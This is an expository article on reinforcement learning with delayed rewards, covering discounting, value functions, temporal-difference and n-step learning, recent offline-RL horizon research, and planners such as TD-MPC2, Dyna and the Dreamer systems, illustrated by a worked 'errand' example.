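# Planning for delayed rewards with learned value predictions and reward shaping

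## Delayed rewards, present costs and the idea of value

Many worthwhile actions require a sacrifice now and bring a reward later. A person might spend an evening filling in a tedious expense claim and receive the money a week later. Filling in the claim is a mistake if judged only by what the evening brings. To do it anyway, the person must have something that evening that represents next week's money.

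Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two most important distinguishing features. Most of the methods in the book deal with delay by using a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation.

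### Reward, return and value

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (a description of its situation) and picks an action, and the environment then produces a reward and a new state. The agent chooses using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For the person with the expense claim, "at the kitchen table" leaves out too much to be a state, because what happens next depends on whether the claim has been submitted.

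A reward is the single number that the agent receives at one step, and a cost is a negative reward. We assume that a dull evening and a sum of money can be measured on the same scale. Sutton and Barto call the general version of this assumption the reward hypothesis, the idea that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Murphy (2025) comments in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Whether the hypothesis is true matters little for an errand with one cost and one payment.

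The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the agent's action at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The terms after the first add up to γ times the next step's return, so Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, an identity that most of what follows depends on.

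Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return stays finite even when the interaction never ends. Discounting also favours speed. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Sutton and Barto pose an exercise about a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve with training, because every escape gives the same return of 1, however long it took. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes discounting as mathematically the simplest way to handle interactions of unbounded length. So a discount factor need not represent impatience and is often a convenience, but it still affects what the agent does.

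The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s first and follows the policy after that. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

A reward is received at a single step, while a state's value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on. The value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves about a grid of 25 squares and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom row. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent to a square farther from the edge. If the agent moves at random with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A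 has a value of only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the agent tends to bump into the edge afterwards. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward. Under the best policy, A's value rises to 24.4 because the agent keeps returning to it. The reward at A is 10 in both cases, but its value depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, so a value is always defined for a particular policy.

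The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward on the next step, s′ is the next state, and r + γV(s′) is the return the agent can expect if both occur. The probability that they occur after action a in state s is p(s′, r | s, a), and the probability that the policy picks action a in that state is π(a | s). The two sums (Σ) average over all possible actions, next states and rewards. The value of a state is therefore the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

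For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV∗(s′)]

This second form explains how a number available now can represent a later reward. An agent that has V∗ and can work out where each action leads needs to compare its options only one step ahead. Greedy choices, which consider only immediate consequences, are ordinarily short-sighted, but Sutton and Barto point out that they are optimal in the long run when made using V∗, because V∗ already accounts for all the rewards that may follow. An agent that has Q can pick the action with the largest value without looking even one step ahead or knowing where actions lead.

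### The errand

The expense claim makes a convenient small example, "the errand", with four states and one real decision. In s0 the agent may refuse, which pays 0 and ends the matter, or start, which pays −2 and leads to s1. The steps from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3 pay nothing. The step from s3 to the end pays +10. Nothing is random, so the Bellman equation reduces to simple arithmetic, and it is easiest to work backwards from the payment, with γ = 0.9:

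- V(s3) = 10
- V(s2) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V(s1) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1
- V(s0) = −2 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 5.29

Starting is worth 5.29 and refusing is worth 0, so starting is the better choice. Summing the discounted rewards gives the same value for starting. The cost contributes −2 now, and the payment of 10 three steps later contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, for a total of 5.29.

The steps out of s1 and s2 both give zero reward, yet the value rises from 8.1 at s1 to 9 at s2 as the reward gets nearer. V(s1) does not include the −2, because the agent has already received it by the time it reaches s1, and value counts only future rewards.

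The advantage of starting depends on what the agent usually does. For an agent that tosses a coin in s0, the state is worth half of 5.29, or 2.645, so starting has an advantage of +2.645 and refusing has an advantage of −2.645. For an agent that always starts, starting is still worth 5.29, but so is the state, so starting has an advantage of zero and refusing has an advantage of −5.29.

### How much delay a reward can bear

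The errand is a case of a general rule. If an agent can pay a cost c now for a reward R that comes n steps later, and refusing pays nothing, it should accept only if

γⁿ R > c

With γ = 0.9, the left side is 7.29, which exceeds the cost of 2. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.125 × 10 = 1.25, so the agent should refuse. The agent breaks even at γ ≈ 0.585.

| State | Reward on the next step | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
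|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | −2 (start) or 0 (refuse) | 5.29 (start) | 0 (refuse; starting is worth −0.75) |
| s1 | 0 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| s2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| s3 | +10 | 10 | 10 |

For the same 2 and 10, γ also determines the longest wait the agent should accept. This limit is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 15 at 0.9, and 160 at 0.99, so a small change in γ near 1 changes the limit greatly.

If refusing the errand also earns a reward, the value of starting must exceed that reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent offered a reward of 6 for staying at home should stay. If the errand's reward is uncertain, the left side of the rule is multiplied by the probability of receiving it. With γ = 0.9, the errand is worth starting only if that probability is above about 27%.

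Murphy connects discounting with uncertainty by noting that γ can be read as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.9, the errand then has a 10% chance of failing at each of three steps, which leaves a 72.9% chance of collecting the reward of 10.

Because γ applies per step, how far-sighted it makes an agent depends on how long a step lasts. In Murphy's illustration, steps of a tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 give a horizon of roughly two seconds. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts once a day values a reward one week away at 93% of its immediate value, while an agent that acts once a minute values it at practically nothing.

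Changing γ can reverse a choice even when neither option involves a loss. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which an agent repeats one of two loops forever. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, while the right loop gives 0 and then 2, so its undiscounted total is twice as large. With discounting, each trip is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the left loop is better at γ = 0, the two are equal at γ = 0.5, and the right loop is better at γ = 0.9.

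### Why an agent may refuse a worthwhile cost

An agent at s0 might refuse for any of three different reasons, and its observable behavior would be the same in each case.

The agent may discount heavily. With γ = 0.5, not starting the errand is the correct choice under the agent's objective, and more experience or more planning will not change it. Anyone who considers the errand worthwhile disagrees with that objective, and the remedy is to change γ. With γ = 0, which Sutton and Barto call "myopic", starting is worth exactly −2.

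The agent may instead have a suitable discount factor but not have learned the value of s1. If γ = 0.9 and all its value estimates begin at zero, it computes −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2 for starting, and refuses. Refusing ends the episode before the agent reaches any state that could correct the estimate, so it will keep refusing unless it occasionally explores by starting. The estimate does not have to be accurate, since any V(s1) above 2.22 makes starting the better choice, and the true value is 8.1.

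An agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it usually has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them. In principle, one could instead solve the Bellman equation, but Sutton and Barto note that this requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and last of these conditions but has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that the computation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Learning from experience is also difficult, because it is hard to assign credit to an action whose consequences arrive much later, a problem Barto raised in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

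The remaining possibility is that the agent plans ahead but stops too soon. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and an accurate model of the errand adds up the rewards it can foresee and counts everything beyond as zero. If it looks one, two or three steps ahead, the total is −2, because the first step gives a reward of −2 and the next two give nothing. If it looks four steps ahead, it includes the discounted +10 and the total rises to 5.29. The agent can't tell from the shallower searches that looking further would change the answer.

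An agent that knows the correct value of s1 needs to search only one step ahead, while an agent that can search all the way to the delayed reward needs no value estimates. Most practical planners search to a limited depth and use an estimated value for the state where the search stops. Neither better value estimates nor deeper search can make up for heavy discounting.

The errand is short, but its reward is already sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Learning and search both become much harder when hundreds of unrewarded steps come before the reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. A subgoal is an intermediate state or condition, such as having the claim approved, that the agent aims for on the way to the final goal. Both can backfire if the designer rewards whatever looks like progress. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded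 for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. They prefer to put knowledge about useful moves into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, and to reward only winning.

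## How an agent learns to predict distant rewards

An agent can work backwards from the errand's payment only if it knows that the payment exists. Otherwise, it has to estimate values from what happens when it acts, and the payment arrives several steps after the decision it should influence.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with the delay by comparing each prediction with the next one. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50%, and on Tuesday at 75%. Monday's forecast now looks too low, and the forecaster can correct it on Tuesday without waiting for Saturday. The example comes from Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), which studied the method separately from the larger programs that had used it and proved that a simple version converges, in expectation, to the correct predictions. Sutton names Arthur Samuel's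 checkers program of 1959 as the earliest and best-known use. For each pair of successive positions, Samuel's program used the difference between its two evaluations to adjust the earlier one.

For an agent that receives rewards along the way, one round of TD learning goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent has a current prediction V(s).
2. It acts, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′.
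3. It computes the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
4. It corrects the prediction: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each correction goes. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, and it has the same form as the identity Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, with an estimate in place of the rest of the return. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. (A later section covers the proposal that dopamine neurons signal something like δ.)

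### Four episodes of the errand

Suppose an agent runs the errand with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of α = 1 and all estimates starting at 0. It updates the corresponding estimate immediately after each step. Because α = 1, each update sets the estimate equal to its target.

| After episode | Q(s0, start) | V(s1) | V(s2) | V(s3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | −2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
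| 4 | 5.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In episode 1, the agent receives a reward of −2 and moves to a state it values at 0, so it estimates that starting is worth −2. The next two steps don't change its estimates, because they give no reward and lead to states it also values at 0. The last step raises V(s3) to 10. In episode 2, the step out of s2 leads to a state now valued at 10, so V(s2) becomes 9. The effect of the final reward reaches s1 in episode 3 and the decision in s0 in episode 4.

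The table assumes that the agent keeps choosing to start. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value stops after episode 1, because it then values starting at −2 and refusing at 0. It has received the payment once and has a correct value for s3, but that value can't move back to s0 unless the agent passes through s2 and s1 again. The agent learns the immediate penalty in one episode, but it needs four to learn that the later reward makes starting worthwhile.

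Occasional exploration solves this slowly. If the agent picks at random in one episode out of ten, it starts the errand about once in 20 episodes, so the three further starts take about 60 episodes on average. High initial estimates work better. If every estimate begins at 10, the agent may try refusing once and learn that refusing brings no reward. Its estimate for starting falls only to 7 after one attempt, then to 6.1 and 5.29, so it never has a reason to stop.

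A smaller learning rate slows the process. With α = 0.5 and initial estimates of 0, the estimated value of starting does not become positive until the sixth episode, again assuming that the agent keeps going.

Sutton discussed this slowness and a remedy, in which the learner stores the episode and updates in reverse order, from s3 back to s0, so that the reward's effect reaches the beginning in a single pass. The learner then has to wait until the episode ends, which gives up one of the method's practical advantages. Reward shaping, covered in a later section, can shorten the delay by placing some reward near the decision.

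### Learning from the whole return

The agent could also skip bootstrapping and wait to see what the episode pays. Methods that do this are called Monte Carlo methods, and their target is the observed return itself:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α(Gₜ − V(Sₜ))

Here Sₜ is the state at step t. The first errand returns 5.29, so with a learning rate of 1 the agent learns the right value in one episode and has no reason to refuse the errand the second time.

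The errand makes Monte Carlo learning look better than it is because nothing in it is random. Suppose the employer pays only half of all claims. Starting is then worth −2 + 0.5 × 7.29 = 1.645, but any single return is either 5.29 or −2. After one rejected claim, the Monte Carlo agent estimates −2, and it needs a small learning rate and many episodes to average out the luck. A TD agent that already has an accurate value for s1, now 4.05, gets the target −2 + 0.9 × 4.05 = 1.645 for s0 every time it starts, whether or not the employer later pays that claim.

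Sutton illustrates the same point with a board game. A player reaches a new position, moves to a familiar one that loses nine times out of ten, and wins anyway. A learner that uses the game's outcome rates the new position as a win. A TD learner rates it as poor because it led to a position that usually loses. But the TD learner is wrong if the familiar position is winning whenever it follows the new one. In that case, the familiar position isn't a Markov state.

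To test the difference, Sutton used a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it ran off one end, and the learner had to predict the chance of leaving on the right. He generated 100 training sets of 10 walks and presented each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing. One-step TD had the lowest average error, and learning from outcomes had the highest. Learning from outcomes minimises the error on the walks in the training set, but in doing so it fits chance patterns in those ten walks and predicts new walks less well.

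### Between one step and the whole episode

An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then bootstraps:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the ordinary TD target, and with n large enough to reach the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return. In the errand example, two-step and three-step targets both give the starting state its correct value in the second episode, and a four-step target does so in the first.

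The choice of n trades bias against variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many samples, and variance is how widely single samples scatter. A one-step target depends heavily on V(Sₜ₊₁), so errors in that estimate carry over to the target. A long target multiplies its value estimate by γⁿ, which reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, but it includes the randomness of n rewards and n steps.

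Instead of fixing one n, the agent can average over all of them. The λ-return gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Computed that way, it would require waiting for the end of the episode. Eligibility traces give nearly the same result as the agent goes along. Each state carries a trace e(s), a number that records how recently the agent visited it. At every step the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and corrects every state in proportion:

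V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

In the first errand, the TD errors are −2, 0, 0 and +10. When the payment arrives, the trace of the starting decision has shrunk to (0.9λ)³, so the estimate for starting becomes −2 + 10(0.9λ)³. This is −2 with λ = 0, 1.73 with λ = 0.8 and 5.29 with λ = 1. Any λ above about 0.65 makes the estimate positive after one episode, which is enough for a greedy agent to start again.

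In Sutton's random walk experiment, the best λ was about 0.3 when the learner saw each training set only once. Sutton attributes this partly to one-step TD carrying information back slowly, which was not a handicap when the learner saw the same walks repeatedly.

Generalized advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the same weighting to advantages. Many modern agents use a critic to estimate state values and then make each action more or less likely according to its estimated advantage:

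Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The estimate is the current step's TD error alone when λ = 0, and Gₜ − V(Sₜ), the observed return minus the critic's prediction, when λ = 1. In the errand, a critic whose values are all 0 gives the action of starting an advantage of −2 at λ = 0, 4.25 at λ = 0.95 and 5.29 at λ = 1. If the critic's values are exactly right for an agent that chooses its action in s0 by coin toss, the advantage is +2.645 for every λ, because all the TD errors after the first are zero. So λ matters most when the critic is wrong or when chance makes the later TD errors vary.

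### How errors build up over long tasks

A small TD error doesn't show that a value is accurate. In episodes 2 and 3 of the errand, the TD error in s0 was zero, yet the estimate for starting was 7.29 too low. The error was zero because the agent's prediction matched the next one, which was also wrong.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, make the relation exact for a chain of H steps with no randomness and no discounting. Let eₜ be the estimate at step t minus its one-step target, and let εₜ be the estimate minus the true value. Then

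εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

The error in a state's value is the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the episode. With discounting, each later error is multiplied by another factor of γ. After episode 1 of the errand, the only nonzero one-step error is −9, at s2, so the error in the value of the state two steps earlier is 0.9² × (−9) = −7.29.

How fast the sum grows depends on whether the one-step errors cancel. If they are random and nearly independent, the typical error at the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, H. One-step errors of about 0.1 then add up to about 2.3 over 512 steps and 6.4 over 4,096. If errors of that size all have the same sign, they add up to about 410 over 4,096 steps. Discounting limits the build-up to errors from roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks to about that many steps.

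Taking the maximum of several value estimates can make errors share a sign. Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value of the best policy, does this in its target, r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a). Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so its average is +0.5. With ten such actions, the average is nearly +1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the maximum tends to select one that is too high, and bootstrapping carries the excess back to earlier states. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the two sets are independent, the average in this example is 0.

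### Testing the problem at scale

The build-up matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try an action to check its predicted value. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would overcome it. They used four of the hardest tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems, or harder versions of them. In one task, a robot arm presses buttons to solve a "Lights Out" puzzle, and in another it rearranges eight cubes. They recorded up to a billion steps for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

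None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them scored zero on the eight-cube task. Using larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks but fell well short of solving them. The same methods did well on versions with fewer cubes or buttons, which suggests that the data contained the information needed to learn.

To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock" with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained one Q-learning agent with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Larger networks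 and lower learning rates did little to help.

They then compared an offline method using one-step targets with the same method using n-step targets (n was 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the cubes). The table shows success rates with a billion recorded steps. The third method in it, SHARSA, also uses n-step values but adds a second policy that picks subgoals, which the later section on hierarchy covers.

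| Task | One-step targets | n-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Only the targets differ between the first two columns, so the puzzle results are good evidence that long chains of bootstrapping limited the learner. The cube result shows that there were other obstacles too. Park and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable, with simplified observations and plentiful, well-spread data. Their n-step methods assume that the recorded behaviour is close to the best available over short stretches, and in the combination lock every 64-step recording contained either only correct actions or only wrong ones.

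### When the recorded actions are poor

That assumption often fails. Suppose a record shows someone starting the errand and then throwing the form away. A multi-step target lowers the estimated value of starting because of the later mistake, although a sensible agent would start and then continue. A one-step target avoids this because it uses the estimated value of what the agent itself would do next.

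For the chain above, Xu and colleagues put the two effects into one approximate formula for the error at the start:

error² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā²

L is the average squared error against the n-step target, and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative when those actions are worse than the agent's own choices. In a task of 1,000 steps with L = 0.01, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. Ten-step targets reduce it to 1 if the recorded actions are as good as the agent's, but if they are worse by only 0.01 on average (Ā = −0.01), the error rises to about 9.1.

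Xu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by inserting wrong actions into the recordings of a combination lock. Without wrong actions, the error from one-step targets grew a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states, while 64-step targets avoided this growth. When the recordings contained any wrong actions, the values learned from 64-step targets diverged.

One remedy is for the learner to decide at every step whether to keep following the record. It compares the recorded action with several alternatives drawn from a model of the recorded behaviour. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target extends through it. Otherwise, the target ends there with the critic's value estimate. On six OGBench task groups, after a million training steps on recorded data and a million more with live practice, this method succeeded 74% of the time,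 compared with 49% for eight-step targets. An otherwise identical learner without the check did worst on average. With the check, 77% of the targets still covered only one step and none covered more than six, so the gain came from extending a well-chosen minority of targets. The check relies on the critic's ranking of actions, which may be poor early in training.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep one-step targets and use longer stretches of the record only as bounds. Acting optimally from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for n steps and acting optimally after that:

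Q∗(Sₜ, Aₜ) ≥ E[Rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ maxₐ Q∗(Sₜ₊ₙ, a)]

Here Aₜ is the recorded action and E denotes the average over chance. The learner is penalized when an estimate falls below this bound, and a matching penalty applies when a later estimate is implausibly high given an earlier one. A single recorded errand shows that starting is worth at least 5.29, so an estimate of −2 has to rise. A record in which someone gives up halfway sets a low bound and does no harm. The method is weaker in random environments, because one lucky recording can exceed the true average. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled version is biased in such environments.

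In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 62%, 12 percentage points behind their own. The gap was only 6 points before live practice began. They also tested a version of their method that treats short runs of actions as single decisions, on robot tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps. It averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets, though with only one training run per task.

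Other recent methods also use targets of flexible length. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, learn values for stretches of different lengths and join the most rewarding ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) learns a model of future states and limits how far ahead that model predicts. The two papers report beating their baselines on 50 and 100 OGBench tasks respectively, but these results don't show which method is better.

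Longer targets shorten the chain only by a constant factor, as *Transitive RL* (2025) points out. With 64-step targets, a task of 4,096 steps still needs 64 links. The paper instead uses a divide-and-conquer method, which computes the value of getting from one state to another from the values of two shorter trips, to and from a state in between. Repeated halving would cover 4,096 steps in 12 levels. The paper reports that the method often outperforms TD and Monte Carlo methods on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, but it applies only to tasks that consist of reaching a given goal.

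### Moving the reward closer

An older line of work changes when the reward arrives instead of changing the targets. In *RUDDER* (2019), Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict an episode's total return from the states and actions so far. Each step then receives a new reward equal to the change in that prediction, and the new rewards add up to the original return. In the errand without discounting, the return is certain to be 8 once the agent starts. If a perfect predictor begins at 0, its prediction therefore rises to 8 when the agent starts, so the agent receives the whole 8 at that step and 0 at every later step. This removes the delay, so the agent no longer needs to carry value back through s1, s2 and s3.

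The hard part is now training the predictor, which must learn from complete episodes which steps mattered. *Align-RUDDER*, a follow-up by Vihang Patil and colleagues, replaced the recurrent network with a comparison of successful demonstrations, so a handful could be enough. Zhizhou Ren and colleagues used randomized return decomposition, which trains a reward for each step directly by requiring the rewards of randomly chosen steps, scaled up, to match the episode's return. In all three approaches, the quality of the new rewards depends on having examples that reached the payment, which an agent that has always refused the errand doesn't have.

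## How a planner uses predicted value to accept a present loss

An agent that has a model of its environment can work out where its actions lead before it takes them. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the reward and the next state. A planner that simulates n steps and uses a learned value estimate for everything beyond gives each plan a score with the same form as an n-step return:

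r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₙ)

Here r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the predicted rewards, sₙ is the last state in the simulation, and V̂(sₙ) is its estimated value. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score.

Suppose a planner that simulates two steps ahead, with γ = 0.9, is deciding whether to start the errand. Without a value estimate, starting scores −2, so the planner doesn't start. With V(s2) = 9, the score becomes −2 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.29, so it does. The simulation ends before the payment, which affects the score only through V(s2).

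The estimate for s2 could be 72% too low without changing the decision, because starting the errand scores above 0 as long as that estimate is above 2.47. Looking further ahead leaves more room for error, because the planner multiplies the estimate by γⁿ. A one-step planner still starts if its estimate for s1 is 5.8 too low, and a three-step planner if its estimate for s3 is 7.2 too low. The same tolerance is harmful if the employer never pays, because any estimate above 2.47 for s2 then makes the agent give up 2 for nothing.

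### Planning at the moment of choice

Murphy distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent runs its model whenever it has to act, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve its values or policy for later use.

Tree search is a decision-time method that branches on the possible actions and applies the value estimate at the ends of the branches. Model-predictive control is another. It searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, describe how TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, does this:

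1. The agent encodes its latest observation as a compact state.
2. It draws many action sequences of a fixed length from a bell-shaped distribution, and adds some that a learned policy proposes.
3. It runs each sequence through the model, adds up the discounted rewards and adds the discounted value of the last state.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the sequences with the best scores and draws again.
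5. After a few rounds it carries out the first action, observes the result and returns to step 1.

Even if the agent replans at every step, it doesn't abandon a worthwhile errand halfway, because at s1 continuing scores 8.1 and giving up scores 0.

### Planning in the background

Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 is the classic background planner. In its simplest form, the agent records each real step in a model, then repeatedly picks a recorded state and action at random and applies the usual TD correction using the reward and next state the model predicts.

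In the previous section, a greedy learner ran the errand once, valued starting at −2 and never tried again. Dyna can correct this estimate without a second errand. After the first errand, the Dyna agent's model contains all four steps. With a learning rate of 1, simulated corrections at s2, s1 and s0, in that order, raise the estimate for starting to 5.29. If the agent draws the four steps at random, this takes 12 simulated corrections on average, because each of the three states takes an average of four draws to come up.

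The Dreamer systems apply the idea with neural networks. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. It trains a world model on the stored experience to predict compact descriptions of future states, the rewards, and whether the episode continues.
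3. Starting from stored states, the policy and the world model together generate imagined sequences of 16 steps.
4. The critic assigns a value to each imagined state, and the agent computes λ-returns that end with the critic's value for the last one.
5. The agent trains the critic to predict these returns, and makes an imagined action more likely if its return was higher than the critic predicted.

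DreamerV3 chooses actions by sampling from its policy, without lookahead, so it has to learn during training to accept a present loss. An imagined sequence that starts with a loss and ends in a state with high predicted value can have a higher return than the critic predicted. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the action that leads to the loss.

A decision-time planner runs simulations before every action, which takes more computation but lets it plan for the exact situation it faces. A background planner needs little computation to choose an action because it relies on past training, which also limits how well it can act.

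### From AlphaZero to Dreamer 4

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combined both kinds of planning in chess, shogi and Go. Given the rules, it searched a tree of moves and used a network to estimate the value of the positions where the search stopped. It then trained the network on the results of its own searches. The only reward was the result of the game, so losing a piece carried no penalty in itself, and the program sacrificed one whenever the resulting positions had a higher estimated value. MuZero (2019) replaced the rules with a learned model and extended the method to Atari video games.

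Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation, although DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts. EfficientZero, which uses tree search, had the best result on a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play per game. But it also used several other techniques and reset levels early, which makes the comparison difficult.

The best-known test of these systems is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to gather materials, make a series of tools and collect the diamond. DreamerV3 learned the task from scratch, without human examples, and every agent found a diamond within 100 million steps of play. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor for nine days.

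DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps ahead, less than a second of play, so its critic has to estimate the value of all later rewards. But with a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away keeps about 10⁻³¹ of its value, which is far too little to justify chopping the first tree. The agent can learn the task because it also earns rewards for other items on the way to the diamond.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave Dreamer 4 a harder version of the task. The agent never played the real game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and it had to work from raw images with mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

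1. The world model learned to predict the recorded video.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards for 20 separate tasks.
3. The agent improved its policy on imagined play, with a value estimate for rewards beyond the end of each imagined sequence.

Across 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a general vision-language model fine-tuned on the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The third phase also improved on Dreamer 4's imitation policy, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

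The DreamerV3 result counts agents that found at least one diamond over a whole training run, so Dreamer 4's 0.7% doesn't mean that it is worse than its predecessor. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts set the agent's next task, so the learned values had to guide it only within each task. The 0.7% therefore isn't evidence that the agent planned its own route to the diamond.

### Plans that end in overrated states

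Because a planner picks the plan with the highest score, it favours plans whose last state it happens to overestimate. The previous section described this bias for a choice among a few actions, but search compares far more candidates. Suppose every plan loses 2 now and leads, two steps later, to a state whose true value is 0, and suppose the value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10 such plans, the highest estimate averages about 1.5, which gives a score of about −0.75, so the agent typically rejects them all. Among 1,000 plans, the highest estimate averages about 3.2 and the score is about +0.6, so the agent typically accepts a loss of 2 with no later gain because it compared more plans.

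Lin and colleagues measured how much TD-MPC2 overestimates value by comparing its estimates with the average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For two tasks with a humanoid that has 61 controls, they were 746% and 2,159% too high.

Lin and colleagues argue that planning can keep an agent from correcting such errors through experience. TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return of its learned policy, but the planner chooses the agent's actions and therefore which states it gets data about. If the learned policy would enter a poor state but the planner avoids it, the estimate for that state stays wrong. Their example is a small graph with two possible endings, one of them overrated. From one starting point, the planner always reaches the better ending, so it never tests the estimate for the other. From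 a different starting point, that untested estimate leads it to the worse ending. A simple greedy agent would have visited the overrated ending at once and corrected the error.

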